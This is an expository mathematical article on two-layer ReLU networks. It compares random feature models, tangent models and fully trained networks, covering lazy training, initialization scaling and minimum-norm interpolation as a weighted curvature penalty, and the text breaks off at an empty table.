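# Random feature models and trained neural networks: lazy training, minimum-norm interpolation and the shape of the learned function

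## Two-layer networks, random features and the tangent model

A two-layer neural network is a weighted sum of many simple functions, called neurons. Training can adjust all of the network's parameters, or it can adjust only the weights in the sum and leave the neurons frozen at their random initial values. If the data set the function to 1 at the origin and 0 everywhere beyond a certain distance, with no data in between, the frozen model fills the gap with a rounded peak. The fully trained network's minimum-norm solution, which fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights, fills it with a pointed peak, like the tip of a cone.

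Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023) ran this comparison numerically in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* and got two visibly different shapes. The frozen model is worth studying because it is the one mathematicians can solve. It is linear regression on unusual inputs, and much of the theory of wide networks shows that they behave like a linear model of this kind. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the simplifying limits from which they expect a theory of deep learning to grow. Among these they include the contrast between "lazy" training, which stays close to a linear model, and "rich" training, which does not.

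### The network and its thresholds

The network takes a list x of d numbers and returns a single number:

f(x) = b0 + Σ a_i σ(w_i·x + b_i), summed over the neurons i = 1, …, m

Here σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Neuron i sums the inputs with weights w_i, adds a bias b_i, applies σ, and contributes a_i times the result to the output. The w_i and b_i are called the inner weights, and the a_i are called the outer weights.

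In one dimension, neuron i is zero on one side of its threshold x = −b_i/w_i and a straight line of slope a_i w_i on the other. A sum of straight lines is a straight line, so f can bend only at thresholds. Crossing threshold i from left to right changes the slope of f by a_i|w_i|, whether w_i is positive or negative. For example, |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x). Both neurons have their threshold at 0 and each adds 1 to the slope there, so the slope goes from −1 to 1.

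With more than one input variable, the bend runs along the hyperplane w_i·x + b_i = 0. The threshold is then −b_i/|w_i|, the hyperplane's position along the direction of w_i. Many small bends at scattered thresholds produce a smoothly rounded surface, while a sharp point at the origin needs a lot of bending at thresholds of zero.

### What the data leave open

Training starts from random weights θ and reduces a loss L(θ), here half the average squared error over the n data points, (1/2n) Σ (f(x_j) − y_j)². Gradient descent does this by repeatedly replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient and η is a small step size.

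A network with m neurons and d inputs has m(d + 2) + 1 parameters. One of Park and colleagues' experiments used 12,000 neurons and 15 inputs, which gives 204,001 parameters. When the parameters outnumber the data points, the network usually has many interpolants, functions that pass through every point. These all have zero loss, so which one training finds depends on the starting weights, the algorithm, or an added penalty.

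The usual penalty is weight decay, which adds

(λ/2) (Σ a_i² + Σ |w_i|²)

to the loss, with a small coefficient λ. Park and colleagues leave the biases out of the sum, a common choice, since a bias shifts a bend without making the function any steeper. The least weight-decay cost at which a network of any width can represent a function is that function's Barron semi-norm, and this is the norm in the pointed "minimum-norm solution" above. A frozen model has its own minimum-norm interpolant, the one with the smallest Σ a_i². The two norms favour different functions, so the phrase "minimum-norm" means little until one says which norm.

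### Random features

The random feature model is named after a technique for speeding up kernel methods. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) that measures how similar two inputs are by the inner product of their features. Kernel methods use only k, so they never have to compute φ, which may be infinitely long, but they need k for every pair of training points. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) reports that training a support vector machine, the standard kernel method at the time, could take days on half a million examples.

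Their remedy was to compute a short, explicit list z(x) of random features whose inner products z(x)·z(x′) approximate k(x, x′), then fit a regularised linear regression on z(x). They used two kinds of features, neither of them ReLUs. The first were cosines, √2 cos(ω·x + b), with frequencies ω drawn from the Fourier transform of the kernel. The second recorded which cell of a randomly shifted grid contained the input. On a forest-cover data set of 522,000 examples, the grid features reached 2.2% error in 25 minutes, while an exact support vector machine took 44 hours to reach the same error. The choice of features mattered a good deal, since the cosines gave 11.6% error.

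The follow-up paper, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, uses a two-layer network whose inner parameters are drawn from a distribution p and held fixed, so that only the outer weights are fitted. It mentions an older precedent, the randomly wired first layers of the earliest neural networks. It also proves that, with n data points and m bounded random features, the error exceeds the best achievable by an amount of order 1/√n + 1/√m. Here "best achievable" refers only to functions whose outer weight at each inner parameter w stays below a constant times p(w). The guarantee therefore excludes functions that rely heavily on neurons the random draw seldom produces. A pointed peak seems to be such a function, since it needs many thresholds close together and a spread-out draw does not cluster them.

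For the ReLU network, the random feature model keeps every w_i and b_i at its random starting value and trains the a_i. The output is then linear in the trained numbers, with fixed features σ(w_i·x + b_i). The thresholds never move. Its kernel is

K_out(x, x′) = Σ σ(w_i·x + b_i) σ(w_i·x′ + b_i)

### The tangent model

The tangent model also fixes its features at the random start, but it keeps a trace of the inner weights' motion. It is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in all its weights. Write a_i, w_i, b_i for the starting values, f_0 for the starting function, and Δ for changes during training. Then

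f_tan(x) = f_0(x) + Δb0 + Σ Δa_i σ(w_i·x + b_i) + Σ a_i σ′(w_i·x + b_i) (Δw_i·x + Δb_i)

where σ′ is 1 if the neuron is on at x and 0 if it is off. The first sum contains the features that come from the outer weights, and they are exactly those of the random feature model. The second sum contains the features that come from the inner weights: for each neuron, the input x and the constant 1, both multiplied by a_i and both switched off on the far side of the starting threshold. The outer group has m features and the inner group m(d + 1). Everything is linear in the Δ's, though plainly not in x.

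Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the network and its tangent model follow nearly the same path until training stops. They also show that the kernel of the tangent model splits along the same line as the features, into K_out plus

K_in(x, x′) = (x·x′ + 1) Σ a_i² σ′(w_i·x + b_i) σ′(w_i·x′ + b_i)

If there are no biases (which also removes the "+ 1") and the w_i point in all directions equally often, both kernels, averaged over many neurons, approach closed formulas in the angle t between x and x′:

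K_out → |x||x′| E|w|² ((π − t) cos t + sin t) / (2πd)

K_in → (x·x′) E[a²] (π − t) / (2π)

Near t = 0, K_in decreases linearly in t, which gives it a corner, while K_out is flat because its terms linear in t cancel. Features from the inner weights can therefore produce rougher functions than features from the outer weights.

Papers differ in which group of features they include in the tangent model. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, compare the full network, the random feature model and the tangent model, but their tangent model contains only the inner group. They also note that every function in this class is a limit of ordinary networks with twice as many neurons, so a wide enough network can approximate it. The construction pairs neurons with almost equal inner weights and large, opposite outer weights, so that [σ((w +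 εv)·x) − σ(w·x)]/ε tends to σ′(w·x)(v·x) as ε goes to 0.

### Three neurons in each model

A very small case shows what moves and what does not. Take one input, keep b0 = 0, and ask for f(−1) = 0, f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. The network starts with these weights:

| Neuron | a | w | b | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |

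The random feature model trains three numbers, the a column. The tangent model and the full network each train nine. At the start, f(−1) = 0 and f(0) = 1, as required, but f(1) = 1 and the target is 0. Neuron 2 is on at x = 1 and off at the other two points, so changing neuron 2 alone can correct the error. To keep the arithmetic short, we hold neurons 1 and 3 fixed in all three models and run gradient descent with very small steps on neuron 2.

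| After training | Random features | Tangent model | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a of neuron 2 | −3 | −1.22 | −1.26 |
| w of neuron 2 | 1 (frozen) | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| b of neuron 2 | −0.5 (frozen) | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Where neuron 2 switches on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Highest value of f between 0 and 1 | 1.25, at 0.5 | 1.25, at 0.5 | 1.06, at 0.11 |

All three fit the data exactly. Between 0 and 1, the random feature model can bend only at 0.5, so f keeps rising past the data point at the origin and then drops steeply. Training all three outer weights would give the same answer, because three weights and three points leave only one solution. In the full network, training on the same error also changes w and b, which moves the threshold and the peak most of the way to the origin.

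In the tangent model, w and b change by more than in the full network, yet the threshold stays at 0.5 because the σ′ in its features is evaluated at the starting weights. In the full network, the change in the bias would move the bend to the left. In the tangent model, it takes effect all at once at 0.5, where f drops from 1.25 to 0.58. No ReLU network can jump like this, because ReLU networks are continuous. The expansion is poor here because one neuron makes the whole correction, and its inner weights move by a third or more of their starting size. If thousands of neurons shared the correction, each might move very little, and the tangent model could then be an excellent approximation.

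### The size of the random start

How far weights move relative to their initial values depends on how large those values are. The two standard initialization schemes both depend on a layer's number of inputs n_in and outputs n_out.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, wanted signals to keep the same variance as they pass through many layers. Going forward this requires a weight variance of 1/n_in, and for gradients going backward 1/n_out. Their compromise, known as Xavier or Glorot initialisation, is

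standard deviation = √(2/(n_in + n_out))

or, equivalently in variance, a uniform draw between −√(6/(n_in + n_out)) and +√(6/(n_in + n_out)). The derivation treats the neurons as roughly linear, which ReLUs are not. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, redid it for ReLUs. A ReLU zeroes half of a symmetric signal and so halves its mean square, and doubling the weight variance makes up for the loss:

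standard deviation = √(2/n_in)

With this start their 30-layer network trained, while the same network with Xavier weights stalled; at 22 layers both trained.

Depth is not a concern in a two-layer network, but the two recipes still initialize it very differently. The inner layer has n_in = d and n_out = m, and the outer layer has n_in = m and n_out = 1.

| | Inner weights | Outer weights | Typical size of a_i times w_i |
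|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | √(2/(m + d)) | √(2/(m + 1)) | of order 1/m |
| He | √(2/d) | √(2/m) | of order 1/√m |

With 15 inputs and 12,000 neurons, the outer weights have a standard deviation of about 0.013 under both Xavier and He initialization. The inner weights have a standard deviation of 0.013 under Xavier and 0.37 under He, which is 28 times larger.

Both recipes set the biases to zero, but a random feature model needs random biases as well as random weights. With every b_i = 0, all thresholds sit at the origin and f follows a straight line along each ray from the origin, so it cannot fall from 1 and then level off at 0.

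The gain, written γ here, multiplies the standard deviation in these formulas. In PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, it is an optional setting of the Xavier routine, which then uses the standard deviation γ√(2/(n_in + n_out)). Multiplying all inner and outer weights, biases included, by γ leaves every threshold unchanged and multiplies the starting output by γ², one factor from each layer. The output scale α instead multiplies the output of the whole network throughout training. Chizat and colleagues also write α for the output scale, but Park and colleagues use it for the gain.

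## When inner weights stay near their initial values

The tangent model did badly in the three-neuron example because one neuron's inner weights had to move a long way. Training is lazy when the loss gets close to zero before the features change much. Chizat and colleagues compared how fast the loss falls with how fast the features change, using one number that depends only on the initial weights and the labels.

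### How fast the loss falls and how fast the features change

Let h(θ) be the list of the network's outputs at the n training points when its weights are θ, let y be the list of labels, and take the squared loss L = ½|h(θ) − y|². Leaving out the 1/n changes only the step size. The derivative Dh describes how each output responds to a small change in each weight, and the tangent model keeps Dh at its starting value. The second derivative D²h is the rate at which Dh changes as the weights move. Below, |Dh| and |D²h| mean the largest effect that weight changes of unit length can have.

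Now take one gradient step of small size η. The weights move a distance η|∇L|, so to first order

relative fall in the loss ≈ η |∇L|² / L

relative change in Dh ≤ η |∇L| · |D²h| / |Dh|

Training is lazy when the first quantity is much larger than the second. Dividing the second by the first leaves L|D²h| / (|∇L||Dh|). For the squared loss the gradient is the transpose of Dh applied to h − y, and its length is roughly |Dh||h − y|. Putting that in and dropping a factor of ½ gives

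κ = |h(θ_0) − y| · |D²h(θ_0)| / |Dh(θ_0)|²

and the criterion is κ ≪ 1.

κ is the product of two factors. The first, |h − y|/|Dh|, is roughly how far the weights must move to remove the error. The second, |D²h|/|Dh|, is the relative change in the features per unit of distance moved, so κ is roughly the relative change in the features by the time the network fits the data. A small κ is enough for lazy training, but some models train lazily with a large κ.

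### Output scale and a start at zero

Multiplying the network's output by α multiplies both Dh and D²h by α, so

κ = (1/α) · |αh(θ_0) − y| · |D²h(θ_0)| / |Dh(θ_0)|²

If the starting output is zero, the starting error is |y| for every α, and κ falls as 1/α. This argument is not specific to neural networks. Almost any smooth model with a zero starting output becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough number. With a nonzero starting output, the error grows with α, and κ approaches |h(θ_0)||D²h|/|Dh|² instead of zero.

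One can make the starting output zero by drawing half of the neurons at random and giving each a twin with the same w_i and b_i and the opposite a_i. With b0 = 0, the twins cancel at every input. Training can still start, because a gradient step changes the two outer weights by the same amount and the two inner weight vectors by opposite amounts, so the twins' effects on the output add instead of canceling. For models without this structure, one can subtract the starting function from the output, which doesn't change Dh.

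Chizat and colleagues prove their result for any fixed training time T, assuming the model's output is zero at initialization. They divide the loss by α², which rescales time without moving the minima.

| Quantity, at any time up to T | Size |
|---|---|
| Distance of the weights from their start | O(1/α) |
| Distance between the network's weights and the tangent model's | O(1/α²) |
| Gap between the network's output and the tangent model's | O(1/α) |

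The proof assumes that Dh changes at a bounded rate near any given weights, and that the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate as the outputs vary. The loss need not be convex. The hidden constants may grow exponentially with T, though, so this theorem alone gives no guarantee about training to convergence. For the squared loss, a sharper version bounds the gap after about k gradient steps, as a fraction of the starting error, by k² times a quantity like κ. The 1/α bounds hold for all time if the loss is also strongly convex and any small change in the n outputs can be produced by some small change in the weights, except that the bound on the distance between the two sets of weights becomes O(log α/α²).

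A lazy network also agrees with its tangent model on inputs outside the training set, provided the network is smooth there too. It then interpolates between the data points in the same way as the tangent model.

Because σ′ jumps for ReLU, the network's output at the training points is smooth in the weights only until a threshold crosses one of those points. The sharper bound needs smoothness only in a small ball around θ_0, so it applies to a ReLU network if α is large enough that no threshold reaches a training point. This condition is hard to meet in a wide network, where some thresholds start very close to a training point. Chizat and colleagues leave the non-smooth case to others.

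### One label at two output scales

A small example has one training point, x = 1 with label 1, and one pair of neurons. Both neurons start with w = 1 and b = 0, so their thresholds start at 0, and their outer weights start at 1 and −1. Gradient descent with very small steps trains all six weights, and b0 stays at 0. Here |Dh|² = 6 and |D²h| = √2, so κ = √2/(6α), or about 0.24/α.

| After fitting the label | α = 0.1 | α = 10 |
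|---|---|---|
| κ | 2.4 | 0.024 |
| Size of every weight change in the tangent model | 1.67 | 0.017 |
| Neuron 1: a, starting at 1 | 2.71 | 1.017 |
| Neuron 1: w, starting at 1 | 2.35 | 1.017 |
| Neuron 1: b, starting at 0 | 1.35 | 0.017 |
| Neuron 1: threshold | −0.57 | −0.017 |
| Neuron 2: a, starting at −1 | −0.71 | −0.984 |
| Neuron 2: threshold | 1.00 | 0.017 |

At α = 10, every weight moves by less than 2%, almost exactly as the tangent model predicts. At α = 0.1, the weights of neuron 1 more than double. The threshold of neuron 2 moves from 0 to the training point, where the neuron becomes inactive, and only neuron 1 reduces the remaining error.

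Both networks output 1 at x = 1, but they differ to the left of it. The network with α = 0.1 is zero up to x = −0.57 and then rises in a straight line to the data point. The network with α = 10 climbs from 0 to 0.34 inside a strip about 0.03 wide around the origin, and then rises in a straight line to 1. In the tangent model, the function jumps from 0 to 1/3 at the origin, where the two thresholds started.

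### What width does

Lazy training can also arise without a deliberate choice of α. Suppose the weights start at ordinary sizes and the network multiplies its sum over m neurons by a factor s(m). A change in one neuron then changes the output by s(m) times as much. If all m neurons change the output in the same direction, each needs to move by about 1/(m·s(m)) to shift it by a fixed amount. This distance is 1/√m when s(m) = 1/√m, so it vanishes as the width grows, but it stays of order one when s(m) = 1/m.

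The criterion κ leads to the same place. Every neuron adds to the sensitivity, so |Dh|² grows like m·s². The second derivative does not add up in this way, because none of its entries mixes the weights of two different neurons, and |D²h| stays of order s. The starting output is a sum of m terms with random signs, so its size is about √m·s. Together these give

κ ≲ 1/√m + 1/(m·s(m))

which Chizat and colleagues prove for smooth neurons whose starting contributions average to zero. The factor 1/√m looks harmless, since it is exactly what keeps the starting output at a fixed size as m grows. But it makes κ vanish. With 1/m, the second term does not shrink, and the neurons keep moving in the limit. One can then follow them as a distribution that evolves by a partial differential equation, the so-called mean-field limit.

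For Xavier and He initialization, s is the product of the two layers' standard deviations:

Xavier: s = 2/√((m + 1)(m + d)), which is close to 2/m once m is much larger than d

He: s = 2/√(md)

Xavier belongs with 1/m and He with 1/√m, because Xavier's inner weights shrink as the network widens and He's do not. In the setting of Park and colleagues, with 15 inputs and 12,000 neurons, m·s is about 2 for Xavier and 57 for He. By the estimate above, shifting the output by 1 would require the weights to change by about half their starting size under Xavier and about 2% under He, although under He the change is split unequally between the two layers.

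Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) made this classification rigorous for ReLU networks in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*. They let s fall as m^(−p) and measure how far the inner weights move relative to their initial length. If p is below 1, the largest relative movement during training tends to zero as m grows. If p is above 1 and the two layers start at equal size, it tends to infinity. He initialization has p = ½, while Xavier initialization and the mean-field scaling are at the boundary, p = 1.

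They also fitted four points on a line with 1,000 neurons at several values of p. The curve was rather jagged at p = 0.5 and smooth, like a cubic spline, at p = 1. Smaller initial weights brought it close to straight segments between the points. At p = 1.75, the neurons that mattered had gathered into a few orientations. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, call this "condensation" and report it in other architectures, including a small convolutional network trained from very small initial weights.

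### Learning from a three-neuron teacher

The scaling argument does not establish whether lazy training helps or hurts prediction. Chizat and colleagues tested this with two-layer ReLU networks without biases, training a "student" network on labels generated by a "teacher" network. The teacher has 3 neurons with random weights, scaled so that |a_i w_i| = 1, and the inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere.

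In the main experiment, a student network with 50 neurons trains on 1,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs. It has 5,050 weights, enough to fit the data. The initial weights are normally distributed with variance τ², and the neurons are paired so that their initial outputs cancel. The output scales as τ², so τ² plays the role of α. Averaged over 10 runs, the test loss rose with τ, then levelled off at the tangent model's loss. Because a lazy student might simply have trained for too long, the lowest test loss at any point in training was also plotted.

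A two-dimensional version with 20 neurons and 15 examples shows the cause. When the initial weights were small, the neurons moved until they lined up with the teacher's three directions, but they barely moved when the initial weights were large. Both students reached nearly zero training loss.

The second experiment varied the width m, again in 100 dimensions, with 5 runs for each setting and no pairing. As m grew, the test loss became poor with the factor 1/√m but stayed fairly close to zero with 1/m.

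In a third experiment, the student, again with 50 neurons, trained on a stream of new examples. It had too few neurons to become accurate without moving them. At large τ, training stopped at a poor local minimum near its starting point, as the paper's theory predicts for such students. At small τ, the student did well. For a band of τ in between, the loss was still falling slowly when the run ended.

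This test is strong evidence that a lazy network can fit the training data and miss the structure behind it. But the test favours networks whose neurons move, because the teacher has the same form as the student and its labels depend on only 3 of 100 directions. Their advantage could well be smaller for a target that does not depend on only a few directions.

Simon and colleagues reproduced the two-dimensional result in 2026 with 200 neurons and a factor α/m in front of the sum. At α = 0.1 the student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions, and at α = 30 they barely moved while the loss fell. The estimate 1/(m·s) gives a required movement of about 1/30 at α = 30, which is consistent with the small movement they observed.

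### The boundary at finite width

An infinitely wide network is either lazy or not, but at finite width m the transition is gradual. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports experiments that located this transition by separately varying m and an extra output scale α in networks with the usual 1/√m scaling. The test-error curves for different widths collapsed onto each other when plotted against α√m. By the time α√m reached about 1,000, they had settled at the error of the tangent kernel frozen at initialization. The crossover out of the lazy regime occurred at α of order 1/√m.

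*A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) gives a short explanation of when the linear picture fails. The output changes by about α/√m per unit change in the input to one neuron's activation function. By the end of training, that input has therefore changed by about 1/(α√m), and the linear picture must fail when this change reaches order one. This is the earlier count with s = α/√m. A network with m = 10,000 neurons and α = 1 should see changes of about 1%, and α would have to be lowered to about 0.01 to leave the lazy regime.

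Proofs guarantee much less than these estimates suggest. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) wrote out the full lazy-training argument in Lean, where a computer checks every step. The theorem covers a two-layer network with the factor 1/√m, paired neurons with outer weights ±1, and frozen biases. With high probability over the random initialization, the training error decays exponentially and each neuron moves by at most a constant times 1/√m. The theorem requires a smooth activation, such as the tanh used in the checked example, so it does not cover ReLU.

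The theorem assumes an enormous width, which grows as (n/λ)⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width tangent kernel at the data points. This width is a few times 10^15 neurons for 16 data points in 8 dimensions, and at least 10^16 for 32 points in 16 dimensions. These widths are sufficient, but the theorem does not imply that they are necessary.

Zhu also found that the argument for the expected 1/√m gap to the tangent model works if one measures movement in weight space by Euclidean length over all weights, as the estimate |D²h| ≈ s above does. If one instead uses the largest change in any single neuron, the second derivative can be of order √m, and the argument gives no useful bound. For classification with convex losses that meet its conditions, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) gives an almost equally good bound of a constant times (log m)^c/√m at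 all training times.

Fitting the data takes far less width than Zhu's theorem requires. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, studied the part of the tangent model that comes from the inner weights. They prove that, for random inputs on a sphere, it can fit n arbitrary labels once m·d exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. In their simulations with d = 20, the training error dropped abruptly to zero where m·d passed n. A tangent model that fits the data may therefore exist at modest widths, but this doesn't guarantee that the real network stays near it.

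Inner weights may well not stay near their initial values if the data set grows with the network's width. The classical limit fixes the data set and lets the width m go to infinity. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) instead lets the number of examples grow in proportion to m. In that limit, the inner weights move a finite distance, even with the standard 1/√m factor.

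Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyze how these networks change during training. They hold n/(md) fixed, keep the inner weight vectors at length one, and use noisy labels that depend on a single hidden direction in the inputs. They use methods from statistical physics and replace the network's errors with Gaussian ones, but simulations of actual networks closely match their results.

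With a 1/√m initialization, training is lazy at first. The inner weights move by about 1/√m, and training and test error fall together to roughly the level of a linear fit. Later the inner weights move by an amount of order one. Training error keeps falling, but test error stays flat because this movement is unrelated to the hidden direction. The network is no longer close to its tangent model, yet it has not learned the useful feature, so large movement of the inner weights is not proof of useful feature learning.

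From a 1/m start, the neurons align with the hidden direction early, and in the simplest case the test error falls close to the level set by the noise. If training continues for a time of order m, the outer weights grow to order √m, their size in a lazy start, and the network begins to fit the noise. The alignment then fades, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data.

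## The minimum-norm interpolant of a random feature model

A random feature model is linear in its trained weights, so one can calculate exactly where gradient descent stops. That point depends on the data and the initial outer weights. For a wide network with one input, the trained function is roughly the curve through the data with the least total squared curvature.

### Where gradient descent stops

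Let Φ be the matrix of features at the training points, with one row per data point and one column per neuron, so that Φ_ji = σ(w_i·x_j + b_i). Let a be the list of outer weights and y the list of labels, and keep b0 = 0. The outputs at the training points are Φa, and each gradient step on the squared loss is

a ← a − (η/n) Φᵀ(Φa − y)

Every step adds some combination of the rows of Φ to a. The stopping point must therefore be a0 + Φᵀc, where a0 is the starting value and c is a list of n numbers. If the n rows are linearly independent and the step is small enough, the error goes to zero, so Φ(a0 + Φᵀc) = y. Solving for c gives

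a = a0 + Φ⁺(y − Φa0), with Φ⁺ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹

Starting from a0 = 0, gradient descent reaches a = Φ⁺y, where Φ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Φ. This is the interpolant with the smallest Σ a_i². Any other interpolant differs from it by a vector v with Φv = 0. Such a v is perpendicular to every row of Φ and hence to Φ⁺y, so adding it increases Σ a_i² by the squared length of v. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the convergence of gradient descent to this interpolant as a standard fact, valid when η/n is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ.

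For any other start, rearranging the formula separates what the labels determine from what the start determines:

a = Φ⁺y + (I − Φ⁺Φ)a0

The second term is the part of a0 perpendicular to the rows of Φ, and gradient descent never changes it. If the entries of a0 are independent with equal variance, this part contains, on average, a fraction 1 − n/m of the squared length of a0. With 3 data points and 12,000 neurons, that is 99.975%. The term adds to the learned function the initial random function minus the minimum-norm interpolant of its values at the training points. This difference is zero at every training point, so it does not affect the training loss.

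With the paired start, all of a0 remains after training but adds nothing to the output, so the trained function is the minimum-norm interpolant even though the weights do not have the smallest possible norm. Weight decay on the outer weights also removes the leftover function, because the penalised loss has a single minimum that does not depend on the initial weights.

### Very many neurons

From a zero start, the trained function is a weighted sum of n kernel functions, however many neurons there are:

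f(x) = Σ_j c_j K_out(x, x_j), with ΦΦᵀc = y

As the width m grows, more neurons share the work and each a_i shrinks like 1/m. To take the limit, write a_i = a(w_i, b_i)/m, where a(w, b) is a fixed function of a neuron's inner weight and bias. Sums over neurons then become averages over the distribution from which the w_i and b_i come:

f(x) → E[a(w, b) σ(w·x + b)]

m Σ a_i² → E[a(w, b)²]

The minimum-norm interpolant is the f of this form that passes through the data with the smallest E[a(w, b)²]. Its kernel is k(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b)]. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) proves that the width-m solution lies within order 1/√m of this interpolant on any bounded region if w and b have finite fourth moments.

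### From outer weights to curvature

The norm E[a²] is a statement about weights. With one input, it can be turned into a statement about the shape of f.

Describe each neuron by its inner weight w and its threshold c = −b/w. Since f bends only at thresholds, its second derivative at x comes only from the neurons whose threshold is at x:

f″(x) = p(x) E[a|w| given c = x]

where p is the density of thresholds. Many choices of a give the same f″, and the cheapest puts a in proportion to |w| among neurons that share a threshold. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (E[a|w|])² ≤ E[a²] E[w²], which becomes an equality exactly in that case. The neurons with threshold x thus add at least f″(x)²/(p(x) E[w² given c = x]) to the norm. Adding up over all x gives

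smallest E[a(w, b)²] = ∫ f″(x)²/ζ(x) dx, with ζ(x) = p(x) E[w² given c = x]

The function ζ is a density of thresholds, with each neuron weighted by w². If w and b have joint density q, then ζ(x) = ∫ |w|³ q(w, −wx) dw. A given amount of curvature adds less to the norm where ζ is larger, and the model cannot produce curvature where ζ is zero.

The formula does not count the outer weights needed to produce a straight line. Two neurons with the same threshold, opposite inner weights and opposite outer weights add up to a straight line, since σ(x − c) − σ(c − x) = x − c. This line has no curvature, so it adds nothing to the formula's value. The formula is exact only if the model includes a straight line ux + v whose coefficients are not penalized. Otherwise it is a lower bound.

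Three papers reach versions of this result under different assumptions.

*Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) studies infinitely many neurons with frozen inner weights and outer weights that start near zero. Theorem 5 of the paper assumes that w and b have finite second moments and that the density of b given w is bounded. It gives the integral of f″² divided by a weight that contains |w| where ζ contains |w|³. Jin and Montúfar attribute the difference to a typo in the computation. The two weights agree when every neuron has |w| = 1. Under Theorem 5, the solution is also a cubic spline, a smooth chain of cubic pieces, if b given w is uniform on an interval. With the corrected weight, this holds over the inputs x for which wx falls inside that interval for every w.

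Jin and Montúfar train the whole network by full-batch gradient descent, with outer weights of order 1/√m and inner weights of order one. At this scale, training the inner weights makes a vanishing difference. Their Theorem 1 assumes that w and b have a joint density with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that a suitable line ux + v has been subtracted from the labels. With high probability, the trained network then fits the data and lies within order 1/√m of the solution between the outermost data points. The integral in their theorem contains the curvature of f minus the initial function, so the solution minimizes the weighted curvature of the change during training rather than of f itself.

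Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, charge for the straight line. They split f into f₊, built from neurons that switch on to the right, and f₋, built from neurons that switch on to the left. When the weights and biases are symmetric in sign, the norm is

2∫ f₊″(x)²/ζ(x) dx + 2∫ f₋″(x)²/ζ(x) dx

minimised over all such splits. Their Theorem 3.9 is for frozen inner weights and a fixed positive amount of weight decay, and it allows quite general losses. As the width grows, the trained function and its slope converge in probability, uniformly on any bounded interval. The theorem requires all thresholds to lie in a bounded set, with a continuous density that stays away from zero there. This excludes Gaussian weights and biases, and even independent uniform ones, because a small w can put a threshold arbitrarily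 far out. Heiss and colleagues expect that they can relax this condition.

They also show with an example that the straight line matters. If every label is 1, the curvature formula predicts the constant function 1, but the minimum-norm function turns upwards outside the data because a constant requires nonzero outer weights. With labels of 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1, inner weights of ±1, and thresholds uniform on [−2, 2], the function stays between 0.99 and 1 over the range of the data but reaches 1.17 at x = 2.

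Stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as weight decay. If the loss is the plain sum of squared errors, training from zero for a time T fits a fraction 1 − exp(−2Ts) of the error along a direction in which ΦΦᵀ has eigenvalue s. Weight decay of strength λ fits a fraction s/(s + λ). Both fit the directions with large s first, which are typically the smooth ones. Heiss and colleagues match the two by setting λ = 1/(2T(e − 1)). In their test with 4,096 neurons and 16 noisy samples of a sine wave, the early-stopped network, the network with weight decay and the corresponding smoothing spline almost coincided between −1 and 1.

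### Three data points

The data (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) show what this norm does to a peak. Suppose the line is free. If f is the minimiser, adding a small function h that is zero at the data points must leave the cost unchanged to first order, so ∫ (f″/ζ) h″ dx = 0 for every such h. Integrating by parts twice shows that f″/ζ must be

- a straight line between neighbouring data points,
- continuous across them, and
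- zero at the outermost ones.

With uniform thresholds, ζ is constant over the data, so f″ itself is made of straight lines and f is a cubic on each interval. This is the natural cubic spline. The data are symmetric, so f′(0) = 0, and on [0, 1] the second derivative must be −C(1 − x) for some constant C. Integrating twice from f(0) = 1 gives f(x) = 1 − Cx²/2 + Cx³/6, and f(1) = 0 requires C = 3:

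f(x) = 1 − 1.5x² + 0.5x³ for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1

The left side is the mirror image, 1 − 1.5x² − 0.5x³. The top is rounded, with second derivative −3. f(0.5) = 0.69, while straight segments between the points would give 0.5. Beyond the data, f continues in straight lines, with slope −1.5 on the right and 1.5 on the left.

The integral of f″² is 6 for this curve and infinite for the tent 1 − |x|. Rounding the tip of the tent spreads its slope change of 2 over a width δ. This contributes about 4/δ to the integral, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. The norm that a fully trained network minimises is finite for the same tip.

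Charging for the line changes the numbers. Take inner weights of ±1 with equal probability and thresholds uniform on [−T, T]. The kernel formula can then be solved by hand. On [0, 1] the solution is again a cubic, f(x) = 1 − px² + qx³, with

p = 3(4T³ + 1)/(8T³ − 1), q = (4T³ + 4)/(8T³ − 1)

| Thresholds uniform on | f on [0, 1] | f(0.5) | f(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
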